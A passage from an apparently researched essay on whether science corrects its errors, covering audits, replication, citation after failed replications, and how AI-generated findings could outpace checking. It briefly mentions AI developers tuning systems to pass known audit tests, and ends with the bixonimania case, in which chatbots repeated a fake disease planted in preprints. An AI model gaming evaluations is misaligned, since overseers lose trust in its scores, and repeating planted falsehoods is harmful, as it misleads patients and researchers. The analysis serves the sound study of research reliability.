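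In each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the effort level of a productive laboratory, occasionally with a small random change. Careless laboratories publish more, so they are copied more often. In 99.8% of the simulations without audits, effort collapsed and the false-positive rate rose to its maximum.

Barnett and colleagues then added audits of randomly chosen laboratories with at least 50 papers. A laboratory closed if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Audited laboratories raised their effort by five points, and so did their parent and child laboratories. Auditing 1.35% of all papers prevented the spiral in 71% of simulations, and auditing 1.94% prevented it in 95%. The higher rate would cost about $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The cost is low because the auditors read papers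 and question scientists but don't repeat experiments.

The sensitivity tests matter more than these results.

| Change to the version that audits 1.35% of papers | Simulations that avoided the spiral |
|---|---|
| No change | 71% |
| No laboratory ever closes | 90% |
| Auditors misjudge the number of false positives by up to about 20% | 76% |
| Laboratories with 25 papers are eligible | 40% |
| Effort rises by ten points instead of five | 9% |
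| Only the audited laboratory raises its effort | 5% |
| Nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
| Effort is already low at the start | 0% |

Audits help in the simulation almost entirely because it assumes that laboratories try harder after an audit. Closing bad laboratories doesn't help, and audits do almost nothing if effort stays the same. The simulation shows what would happen if audits changed behaviour, but it isn't evidence that they would. A large increase in effort backfires, because the improved laboratories publish less and lose out to careless ones.

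Two other assumptions are doubtful. In the main version, auditors know how many of a laboratory's findings are false, which in reality would require replications that nobody has done. Barnett and colleagues also ran a more realistic version in which auditors look for visible mistakes. The average number of false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers, but the simulations varied so much that the ranges overlap widely. The last row of the table is the most discouraging, because Barnett and colleagues concede that effort may already be low in real science. They recommend a trial with five to ten laboratories.

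### Inspections in practice

Inspections of clinical trials are the longest-running precedent. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit hospitals and other sites to examine research plans and records, according to the Government Accountability Office. The US health department's Office of Inspector General estimated in *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Three-quarters of these inspections were routine. Many of them checked the data behind an application for a new product, usually two or three years after the trial had ended.

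The estimated 1% inspection rate is close to the audit rate in the simulation, but FDA officials chose the sites instead of sampling them at random. The agency had no complete list of trials to sample from, and the watchdog had to use another agency's registry even to estimate the rate. AI-generated findings pose the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody keeps a list of them.

Penalties may also be weaker than inspectors intend. Government Executive (2024) reports that the FDA typically downgraded inspectors' findings of serious deficiencies, and that inspectors told GAO this let drug companies avoid accountability. The number of inspections has at least recovered since the pandemic, from around 650 in the 2021 financial year to more than 1,000 in 2024 (Hogan Lovells, *FDA BIMO inspection trends*), though these totals include other kinds of research inspection.

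There are fewer precedents outside drug trials. Barnett and colleagues mention that Ireland's main science funder introduced random audits of laboratory scientists' experimental details and data. Drummond Rennie, a medical editor, suggested in 1988 that groups of journal editors audit random submissions. The COMPare project later compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their original plans and found that 58 had reported different outcomes from those planned. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a study of whether audits are feasible in university laboratories, argues that claims to have used safeguards such as randomisation are of little use unless someone can verify them.

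### Nobody to punish

An AI system has no job, grants or reputation to lose, so audits can't deter it as they might deter a scientist. The penalty for failing one has to fall on the people who use the system or the company that sells it.

Courts already take this approach with lawyers. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a database of 2,292 court cases worldwide that involved fabricated or suspect AI content. In one, a California court fined a lawyer $5,000 for citing a case that didn't exist. The penalties haven't stopped the practice, although nobody knows how many more cases there would be without them. Opposing lawyers and judges also have a reason to look up each citation, while most readers of a scientific paper never check its data.

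A published error rate could take the place of a penalty for developers. A company that loses customers because its system scores badly has a reason to fix the fault, and one fix can improve every later result, which no audit of a single laboratory could do. But a company that knows which tests the auditors use can tune its system to pass them. Auditors can make this harder by drawing the sample afterwards, from results that scientists have used.

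Random audits help users because they are most likely to check the people who publish the most. At an audit rate of 2%, someone who publishes two papers a year has a 4% chance of at least one audit, while someone who uses AI to publish 100 has an 87% chance. That 87% chance is a strong deterrent if finding one bad paper leads auditors to examine the other 99, but a weak one if the author only has to withdraw that paper.

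## Whether errors are corrected without dedicated replication

Replications and audits cover only a small share of findings, so most errors have to be discovered in some other way. Scientists often assume that this will happen, because science is supposed to be self-correcting.

### The idea of self-correction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the idea its classic form in the late nineteenth century. He argued that investigators may start from very different opinions but will move towards the same answer as evidence accumulates. He defined truth as the opinion on which all investigators would eventually agree. But he set no deadline and accepted that stubbornness might delay agreement for as long as humans exist.

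Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists should make claims that could turn out to be wrong and then try to refute them, because no number of observations can prove a general law but a single reliable counterexample can refute it. The counterexample has to be repeatable, because otherwise nobody could tell it from an accident. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, recall Popper's warning that science without replication would merely catalogue "occult effects".

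In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science, meaning that scientists examine the evidence for a claim before accepting it, whoever made it. He also thought that the mere possibility of replication kept scientists honest. On this view, even rare replications can deter dishonesty, as long as scientists fear them. Random audits work the same way, and both deter little when the chance of a check is close to zero.

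These arguments support the claim that scientists can find any error eventually much better than the claim that they find errors soon enough to prevent most of the harm. Suppose a false finding has a 5% chance of being exposed each year. Someone will almost certainly expose it eventually, but the chance of exposure within ten years is only 40%, and about half of such findings survive for 13 years or more.

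Errington and colleagues, who ran the cancer biology project, believe that science corrects itself, but not very efficiently. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argues that a field's reliability can fall for long periods even if it improves in the very long run. His example is phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull. A physician invented it in 1796, and it flourished for much of the following century. Nobody knows how long one would have to wait to be 90% sure that a field had become more reliable. Ioannidis also rejects the argument that better computers and aircraft prove that science is reliable, because the number of correct results can rise while the number of wrong ones rises faster.

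### How an error can come to light

Scientists probably discover most errors by trying to build on earlier results. Suppose a paper reports that blocking a protein slows tumour growth, and a second laboratory wants to know which genes are involved. If blocking the protein has no effect on the second laboratory's cells, that is evidence against the paper, but the cause could also be a bad batch of chemicals or an inexperienced student.

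One failure is therefore weak evidence. Suppose 30% of such findings are false, and a follow-up fails 90% of the time when the finding is false and 40% of the time when it is true. After one failure, the chance that the finding is false rises from 30% to 49%. Three independent failures would raise it to 83% for someone who knew about all three. If each laboratory moves on without reporting its failure, none of them gets past 49%, and a fourth laboratory starts again at 30%. The follow-up's results also have to depend on the finding, so a paper that only mentions the finding in its introduction can't reveal an error.

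A product that doesn't work is harder to ignore, because a company loses money on it. Bayer and Amgen found so many unreliable papers because they wanted to develop drugs from the findings. But errors are corrected this way only when someone wants to develop the finding, the result is easy to measure, and the company is willing to publish its failures. Neither Bayer nor Amgen named the unreliable papers. People can also keep using something for a long time without noticing that it doesn't work. Doctors bled patients for centuries, partly because many would have recovered anyway.

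Comparing different methods can reveal errors that every repeat of the original study would share. Observational studies once linked vitamin E supplements to less heart disease, but people who take vitamins differ in many ways from people who don't. Large randomised trials, which balance out those differences, found no benefit. This kind of correction requires a second method with different weaknesses, and it requires researchers to take the results seriously, which they don't always do. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) mention in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* that researchers writing about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, kept citing a theory that the protein beta amyloid was involved and ignored several studies that contradicted it.

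A result can also look wrong because it conflicts with an established theory. Physicists doubted the faster-than-light neutrino result from the start because it would have contradicted relativity. This kind of check works only where a theory is precise enough to rule things out and reliable enough to trust over new data. Nutrition research has few theories like that, and someone can usually think of a plausible reason why a food might cause a disease. A trusted theory can also delay acceptance of a true claim. Geologists rejected continental drift for decades, partly because they knew of no force that could move continents.

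Readers can sometimes find an error from the paper alone, without repeating the experiment. A 2024 study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils compared people's estimated exposure with a safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The study gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day instead of 420,000. The estimated exposure of 34,700 nanograms a day therefore looked close to the limit, when it was less than a tenth of it. A chemist noticed the multiplication error, and the journal published a correction.

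Few errors are that visible. In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues found at least some public data for only 4 of the 193 experiments. The papers reported a statistical analysis for 78 experiments, and for 16 of those it was unclear which test the scientists had used. A talk abstract published by the Fetzer Franklin Fund argues that a community serious about self-correction would give critics everything they need to find its errors and reward them for doing so.

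A study's original authors are the people most likely to know about a hidden problem in it. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021), 13 psychologists each explain why they no longer trust one of their own published findings. A survey for the same project suggested that many scientists have had such doubts but few have made them public.

### Replication as a by-product of research

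The published record may understate how much checking goes on, because laboratories often repeat a result before using it. Peterson and Panofsky interviewed 60 members of the board that helps the journal *Science* decide which submissions to review. Most were life or physical scientists. They rarely repeated a study just to test it. "We'd never replicate it for the purpose of replicating it," said a biochemist. But they often repeated part of one to advance their own research.

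Peterson and Panofsky call this integrative replication and contrast it with diagnostic replication, which tests whether a claim is true. A diagnostic replicator copies the original method as faithfully as possible and accepts whatever result it gives. An integrative replicator wants the original result and will change the method to get it, for example by substituting a chemical that is easier to buy.

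Integrative replications reveal more in some fields than in others. Where equipment and techniques are standard, a failure clearly points to a problem with the original paper. A physicist who studies solids said that if one group can do something, another should be doing it within six months. Another physicist thought Jan Hendrik Schön, who fabricated data in the early 2000s, was bound to get caught because so many laboratories were trying to reproduce his results.

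In much of biology, a failure is harder to interpret. An endocrinologist said that his laboratory might try a useful finding six or seven times, and that about half of the findings it tried didn't work well enough to pursue. He guessed that only 10% or 20% would still fail if the laboratory put all its effort into them, but he had no reason to find out. The laboratory needed to decide where to spend its time, and whether a finding was false or just difficult to reproduce didn't affect that decision.

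Several of the scientists nevertheless thought that their fields corrected themselves. They said bad findings disappear because people stop using them and word gets around. Peterson and Panofsky call this organic self-correction, as opposed to formal correction through published refutations and retractions. One parasitologist who tried formal correction repeated a study that made no biological sense to him, failed to get its result and spent two years getting his own paper published. The journal neither corrected nor retracted the original, and he said he probably wouldn't do it again.

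Guttinger (2019), in *A New Account of Replication in the Experimental Life Sciences*, points out that many experiments informally check earlier ones by repeating small parts of them. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether protein X attaches to protein Y through a particular segment of X. She fixes X to tiny beads, mixes in Y, washes the beads and looks for any Y still attached. If she finds none, X may not bind to Y, or she may have damaged X while purifying it. To tell the difference, she mixes another sample of the beads carrying X with a protein that earlier experiments found to bind to the same segment. If that protein sticks, X is intact.

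A positive control is an extra sample that earlier work suggests will give a positive result. Running it also repeats the earlier finding, so Guttinger calls it a micro-replication. When a biologist is only exploring what a molecule might bind to, any known binding partner will do as a control, and the repeat reveals little. When she is testing a specific hypothesis, the control has to match the earlier work closely, and that work is often recent. Guttinger thinks these more informative controls are common but doesn't count them. He accepts that they can't cover every finding in a field, and suspects that psychologists use them less.

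Micro-replications are probably better at confirming sound findings than at exposing false ones. When a positive control fails, a biologist first suspects her own set-up and runs further controls to find the fault. She may eventually replace the control with one that works. Her paper will then report only the successful control, so readers won't learn that an earlier finding failed to replicate.

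The same problem affects integrative replication, because someone who wants a result to work tends to blame themselves when it doesn't. One medical researcher told Peterson and Panofsky that, as a young scientist, he thought he was incompetent because a rival, who was in fact faking data, kept beating him to every result. The interviews are also limited evidence of what laboratories do, since they relied on scientists' own accounts of their work, and those scientists were older and more successful than average.

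If informal checks removed most false findings, the Brazilian project should have found a higher success rate, because it repeated common types of experiment published over two decades. Perhaps nobody had tried to build on most of those papers. That would explain the low rate even if informal checks work when they happen, but it would also mean that most of the literature had not been checked this way.

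### When more research doesn't help

Ioannidis divides positive findings into six groups, depending on whether they are true and what happened when someone tried to replicate them. His estimates for psychology are below.

| Original finding | Replicated, correct answer | Replicated, wrong answer | Never replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | at most 1% | well under 1% | 43% |
| False | at most 1% | 2% | 53% |

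Self-correction in the usual sense covers only the bottom-left cell. He estimates that false findings that pass a replication are more common, because the original investigators often repeat the study themselves and may bring the same biases to it. Makel and colleagues counted replications in psychology and found that only 47% came from an entirely different team.

The total for false findings assumes a prior of 10% and a power of 35%. Under those assumptions, 1,000 hypotheses would yield 35 true positives and 45 false positives, so 56% of positive findings would be false. Ioannidis presents the numbers as illustrations and thinks the share of false, unchallenged findings could range from 30% to 95%, depending on the field. His last column also includes findings that laboratories have repeated without publishing the result. The table is strong evidence that formal correction is rare, but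 it isn't enough to determine whether informal correction makes up for that.

Even a field that replicates constantly can settle on the wrong answer. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) simulated communities of scientists who repeat experiments and combine the results in a meta-analysis. Whether a community reached the correct estimate depended on its resources, its experimenters' biases and its rules about what gets published.

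Suppose a treatment does nothing, and 1,000 teams each compare 25 treated people with 25 untreated people. By chance, about 25 teams find a significant benefit. If journals publish only those 25 studies, the average published benefit is about 0.7 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider large. Another 1,000 studies would add about 25 more papers with much the same average, so the estimated benefit would look more certain but would be no closer to zero.

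Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, argue that Romero underestimates scientists' ability to respond. They think science can still correct itself if scientists value truth and keep developing better methods of inference. Statisticians have developed methods to detect missing studies, though these can't fully recover results that nobody reported. The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, since a commitment to truth is also a feature of the community. Neither side thinks that doing more experiments automatically leads to correction.

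The psychologist Alex Holcombe thinks that faster publication has already made error correction worse. In a passage quoted by Gelman (2014), he argues that checking the growing pile of discoveries became "a losing proposition" for scientists competing for space in prestigious journals. Guttinger gives a reason to doubt this decline, which is that replications made up a slightly larger share of psychology papers after 2000 than in the second half of the twentieth century. But the share was tiny in both periods, and this increase doesn't rule out a decline in other kinds of correction.

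### What happens after someone finds the error

Once an error is found, correcting it still requires scientists to hear about it and change what they do. Hardwicke and colleagues studied four prominent psychological effects that had failed in very large replications. They looked at five original papers, read 604 articles that cited them shortly before or after the replications, and judged whether each citation was favourable. The table gives the two most cited papers.

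| | Ego depletion | Facial feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | using willpower leaves less of it for the next task | moving the face into a smile makes cartoons seem funnier |
| People in the original study | 67 | 92 |
| People in the replication | 2,141 | 2,124 |
| Favourable citations before the replication | 79% | 88% |
| Favourable citations afterwards | 77% | 78% |
| Citing articles that mentioned the replication, 2017 | 20% | 13% |
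| Citing articles that mentioned the replication, 2019 | 18% | 41% |

The facial-feedback paper lost more support than the percentages show, because total citations also fell, from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019. If 78% of the 2019 citations were favourable, the number of favourable ones fell by about a third. Citations of the ego-depletion paper rose from 191 to 199 over the same period.

It can be reasonable to keep believing in an effect after a failed replication, because the replication might have missed a condition that matters, as happened with Loewi's summer frogs. But of the 60 articles that cited an original study favourably and also mentioned the replication, only 31 gave any argument for still favouring the original. Most of the arguments Hardwicke and colleagues found were based on differences in method or circumstances. Their study covers only a few famous cases, and attitudes to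 small psychology experiments were changing anyway, so even the modest decline may have had other causes.

Larger samples show weaker effects of failed replications on citations. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 articles from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. Compared with the studies that replicated, those that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the originals mentioned the replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications from the same project and also found little change in citations. Good Science Project's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* reports that seven years after the project, scientists still cited the failed findings as often as the successful ones.

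These studies follow the same set of papers, so they don't independently confirm one another. The project also published its 100 replications in a single article, which someone looking up one of the original studies could easily miss. The facial-feedback replication had its own article, and many more authors noticed it. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to Replicate Predicts Citation Declines in Psychology*, used a larger and more varied set of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average and that the decline grew over time. That is probably the best estimate for psychology, and it means that most citations continue after a failed replication.

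*Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined data from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had received 153 more citations on average than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

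The size of that gap is doubtful. An earlier comparison by Yang and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in psychology, and a few highly cited papers can dominate an average citation count. Both studies also had only a few years of data after the replications. But if scientists avoided unreliable findings, those findings would be cited much less than reliable ones, and none of these studies found that.

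Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, corrects the literature better than a failed replication does, but far from perfectly. *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) estimated that retraction reduces a biomedical paper's annual citations by about 65%. Few citations made after a retraction mention it: 19 of the 299 examined by Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998), and about 5% of the 13,252 examined by Hsiao and Schneider (2021). Journals retract papers mainly for misconduct or serious error, so an honest result that was wrong by chance usually stays in the literature without any warning.

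Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, because scientists can cite a paper out of habit. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which psychologists who saw replication results did revise their beliefs, though modestly. This suggests that much of the problem is that scientists never hear that a replication failed.

### More findings and fewer follow-ups

Most of the informal routes to correction depend on somebody building on a finding. If AI increases the number of findings faster than the number of projects that build on them, each finding gets fewer follow-ups that could expose an error. Suppose each follow-up has a 10% chance of exposing a false finding. With 20 follow-ups, the chance that at least one exposes it is 88%. If the number of findings grows tenfold while the total number of follow-ups stays the same, each finding gets two, and the chance falls to 19%.

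Each false finding then misleads fewer people, but the total waste still rises. If scientists plan 1,000 projects based on 50 false findings, 20 for each, and drop a finding's remaining projects as soon as someone exposes the error, they waste about 440 projects on average. If they instead plan two projects for each of 500 false findings, they waste about 950, because the errors are usually exposed too late or not at all. Both estimates assume that everyone learns of an error as soon as it is exposed, which the citation studies show is very optimistic.

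AI systems can also carry out follow-ups, so the number of follow-ups may grow too. That would help most in mathematics and computing, where an agent can test whether a result works by using it. In research on existing health data, an agent can produce many follow-ups, but they may all use the same people, so any peculiarity of that sample would affect them all. In laboratory biology, follow-ups compete with other work for equipment.

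Scientists also give some papers far more attention than others. In a study of AI and scientific productivity published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. About 22% of the AI papers received 80% of the citations, which is somewhat more unequal than for other papers. The most popular findings may therefore get plenty of scrutiny while most get almost none.

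They also measured engagement, meaning how often the later papers that cite a given paper also cite one another. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. Researchers who build on an AI paper tend to relate their results to that paper and less often to each other's work. If two of them reach conflicting conclusions about the original paper, readers are less likely to find out.

The study's best-known result is that AI research covers a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread out. The AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. This is a drawback for exploration, but it could make errors easier to find because groups working on the same question can check one another.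 Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping research may help replication.

Among papers that cite the same earlier work, the most similar pairs that don't cite each other are far more alike than the most similar pairs that do. Some teams may be doing nearly the same study without knowing it. Their results could serve as unplanned replications if anyone compared them.

The results for language models are still preliminary, and scientists who choose AI may already prefer crowded, data-rich topics. James Evans, a co-author of the study, told Brown (2026, *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*) that the narrowing reflects where AI is heading and that funders could still change its course.

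AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. This is good for discovery, but it spreads researchers across more proteins, so each new claim may get less scrutiny. Laboratories still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, so direct checks haven't increased along with the predictions.

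### Whether AI can notice the errors

No scientist can read everything relevant to a question, but an AI system can compare thousands of papers, and there is some evidence that this uncovers real problems. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from FutureHouse, the non-profit behind Robin, that took claims from randomly chosen biology papers and searched the literature for evidence against them. The system reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them.

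AI can also find errors within a single paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated figures, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). Most were minor. In mathematics, Axiom's computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026, exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Run before publication, these systems would now catch many errors like the misplaced zero in the kitchen-utensil study, at very little cost.

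Finding a contradiction between papers doesn't show which one is wrong. At the rate FutureHouse reported, a search of 1,000 biology papers would produce about 2,300 contradictions, of which roughly 1,600 would be real. Some would disappear on a closer reading because the experiments used different species or doses. Others would need new experiments to resolve, which would add to the backlog at the same laboratories. But a finding that conflicts with several others is a better candidate for replication than one chosen without that information.

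Organic self-correction depends on specialists warning one another about which results to avoid, and they don't write these warnings down. The paper stays in the literature unchanged, so an AI system searching for hypotheses will find the claim but not the doubts about it. Newcomers to a field have always had this problem, but they can ask a colleague. Laboratories could help by publishing brief notes of failed attempts, which would take a scientist a few minutes with an AI assistant. Many scientists hesitate because a quick attempt may have failed through their own mistake, and a careless note could discredit a sound result.

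AI could more easily help people learn about corrections that already exist. The reference manager Zotero has warned users about retracted papers since 2019, and the Association for Psychological Science describes von Hippel's proposal for similar tools that would check a bibliography for replications. The software would have to judge whether a later study tests the same claim, which is harder than matching a retraction notice but well suited to a language model. Such a tool might have alerted many researchers who cited ego depletion without mentioning that it had failed to replicate. For most citations, though, it would produce no alert, because nobody has published an attempt to replicate the finding.

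## What becomes of results that nobody checks

Most findings that nobody has tried to replicate do little damage, because hardly anyone uses them. The information scientist Vincent Larivière estimated that about a tenth of the scientific papers published in 2006 still had no citations a decade later. A false result that nobody reads wastes only the work that went into it. If AI mostly adds papers that few people read, the number of unchecked results could grow tenfold without misleading many more people. But an AI system that searches the literature can retrieve a paper that no person has ever opened, so false results in obscure papers are more likely to be used than they were before.

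| What happens to the result | Harm if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | the wasted effort of producing it |
| Someone cites it in passing | little directly, but the claim looks better supported |
| Another study uses it as a premise | wasted projects and further false findings |
| A database includes it | copies of the error in many analyses |
| Doctors, engineers or officials act on it | injury, or money spent on something that doesn't work |
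| An AI system retrieves it or learns it in training | the same wrong answer for many people, who may never see the source |

Unchecked results do the most direct harm when people act on them. European guidelines once recommended beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, for many patients about to have major surgery. The guidelines relied partly on trials from a Dutch group, and investigators later judged that group's data unreliable. When British researchers pooled the remaining trials in 2013, they found that starting the drugs before surgery raised the death rate over the next month by 27%.

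### How a claim comes to count as fact

A false claim can become an accepted fact even when scientists test it many times. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this happens. In the model, teams test one claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments rather than exact repeats. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers don't know how many negative results are missing, and they update their belief as if they had seen every result. Testing stops when scientists believe the claim strongly enough to accept it as fact or doubt it enough to reject it.

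The updating rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose each test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A published positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A published negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Readers who start out 50% confident in the claim become 94% confident after one positive result and more than 99.9% confident after three in a row.

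If the claim is false, 100 tests produce about five positive results and 95 negative ones. If journals publish all the positive results but only one in ten of the negative ones, readers see five positive results and nine or ten negative ones, so about 34% of the published results are positive instead of 5%. The table shows the effect of the rule on a false claim that scientists initially give a 50% chance of being true. They accept the claim when that probability reaches 99.9% and reject it when it falls to 0.1%.

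| Share of negative results published | Chance that scientists accept the false claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 90% |

In the model, if journals publish less than about 9% of negative results, the average new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it. Demanding more evidence doesn't help, because the extra evidence is biased in the same way. Scientists in the model nearly always accept true claims.

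Real publication rates can be close to the tipping point. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that 37 of the 38 positive trials appeared as positive papers, while only three of the 24 negative trials appeared as negative papers. Another five negative trials appeared as positive papers.

Selective analysis makes false claims much more likely to be accepted. Suppose researchers try several analyses and report the best, so that the real false-positive rate is 25% while readers still assume 5%. If journals publish a fifth of negative results, the chance of accepting a false claim rises from 6% to about 98%. Even if journals publish everything, the chance is about 12%.

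The model leaves out several things that protect real science. A negative result becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, once most people believe the claim. When Nissen and colleagues add this effect to the model, the scientists in it accept far fewer false claims. Researchers also lose interest in claims that give conflicting results, which leaves many false ones undecided rather than accepted. A false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with other facts, which gives someone a reason to re-examine it.

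### Replication as a sorting process

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models many hypotheses at once. Each published hypothesis has a tally, which is the number of positive results published about it minus the number of negative ones. At each step, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or replicates a published one chosen at random. The tallies of true hypotheses tend to rise, and those of false ones tend to fall. McElreath and Smaldino compare this to chromatography, in which a solvent separates pigments by carrying them along a strip of paper at different speeds.

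The sorting is faster when more of the hypotheses are true and the tests are more accurate. If 10% of new hypotheses are true and tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, most hypotheses with a tally of 2 are true. If only one in 1,000 is true and tests have 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate, a hypothesis needs a tally of at least 5 to be more likely true than false. Replications are also unreliable under the conditions that make first results unreliable.

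The amount of replication has surprisingly little effect on how far to trust a hypothesis with a given tally, but it does change how many hypotheses reach a high tally. Aiming replications at promising but uncertain hypotheses has much the same effect, helping more true ones reach higher tallies without making a high tally more trustworthy.

Several of their examples assume far more replication than real science has. In one, researchers spend 20% of their effort on replication and publish no negative results about new hypotheses. That is about five replications for every new published finding, compared with a few per hundred findings in most fields.

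The two models give different answers on whether publishing negative results is useful. McElreath and Smaldino find that publishing negative results about new hypotheses adds little and can distract replicators, although failed replications are very informative. Nissen and colleagues find no advantage in withholding any result. They object that a tally of positive minus negative results discards evidence. Three positive and four negative results give a tally of −1, the same as a single negative result. But when false positives are very rare and missed effects are common, the seven results together strongly support a claim, while the single negative result counts slightly against it. The objection seems right for readers who can see all the results. Distraction may also matter less as software does more of the searching.

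### If claims multiply and replications don't

Neither paper simulates a surge of new claims while the number of replications stays fixed, so any prediction about such a surge is an inference from their models.

In McElreath and Smaldino's terms, replicated findings would stay as reliable but make up a smaller share of all findings. In the earlier example of a field before AI, laboratories try to replicate 125 of 1,250 findings and succeed with about 66, nearly all of which are true. If AI multiplies the findings by ten without changing their quality, and laboratories still attempt 125 replications, about 66 still succeed, but the share of findings with a successful replication falls from about 5% to 0.5%.

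Reliability also falls if the new hypotheses are less likely to be true. If only 1% of them are true, about 19 of the 125 replications succeed, and only 72% of those findings are true, so one successful replication is no longer close to proof.

In Nissen's model, belief in a claim changes only when somebody publishes a test of it. If the number of claims grows and the number of tests doesn't, belief in most claims stays close to where it started, and they are neither accepted nor rejected. The danger is that people treat them as accepted anyway. If readers start out 50% confident in a claim and consider 90% good enough, a single positive result is enough for them to accept it.

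Where AI can run the tests itself, for example on existing health data, researchers would accept or reject claims sooner. Whether they did so correctly would depend largely on what share of negative results was published. An agent can write up a negative result with very little effort, so AI could raise that share well above the tipping point. If people publish only the agents' successes, the share could fall below it.

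### Building on several unchecked results

Scientists often build on several earlier findings at once, and small doubts about each add up. Suppose a project depends on five findings, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten such findings, it is 35%. To be 90% sure of all five, a scientist would need to be about 98% sure of each. In the field before AI, where 64% of ordinary new findings are true, the chance that five are all true is 11%.

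This arithmetic applies when one false premise is enough to ruin the project. Other conclusions rest on several separate results. Nissen and colleagues give the example of the claim that an enzyme called Dicer starts a process by which cells silence genes. Laboratories tested different parts of that claim in organisms that included fruit flies, yeast, plants and mice. One faulty experiment would have weakened the case without destroying it. If five independent results support the same conclusion and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000.

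Results from one AI system may not be independent. Copies of a model have the same training data and tendencies, and often find the same papers when they search. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping text. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one large set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two random choices among three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

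The table's figures are based on a 10% chance that each result is wrong. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a possible flaw that would make every result wrong.

| | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five premises are all true | 59% | 72% | 90% |
| Two results are both wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Five results are all wrong | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

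Shared errors improve the odds for a project that needs all five premises, because the mistakes tend to occur together. But they also make agreement much less reassuring. With half the risk shared, five matching results are hardly better evidence than two. A laboratory experiment would be a far stronger check than a sixth run of the same system, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

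Shared errors can also make many projects fail at once. Suppose 100 projects each rely on five AI-generated findings, and each finding has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, about 41 of the projects will rely on at least one false finding. If the findings are either all true or all false, there is a 90% chance that no project will and a 10% chance that all 100 will.

### Bixonimania

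The best-documented case of a false claim passing between papers and AI systems involves an invented disease. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up bixonimania, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they planted it in two blog posts and two preprints.

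Anyone who read the preprints should have noticed that they were fake. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial of "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a cartoon villain. The wavelengths it gives for blue light run from green to red. It reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. It also cites research on bixonimania from 2023, before the team had invented the disease.

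Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she only described symptoms, a chatbot first suggested possibilities such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It reached bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

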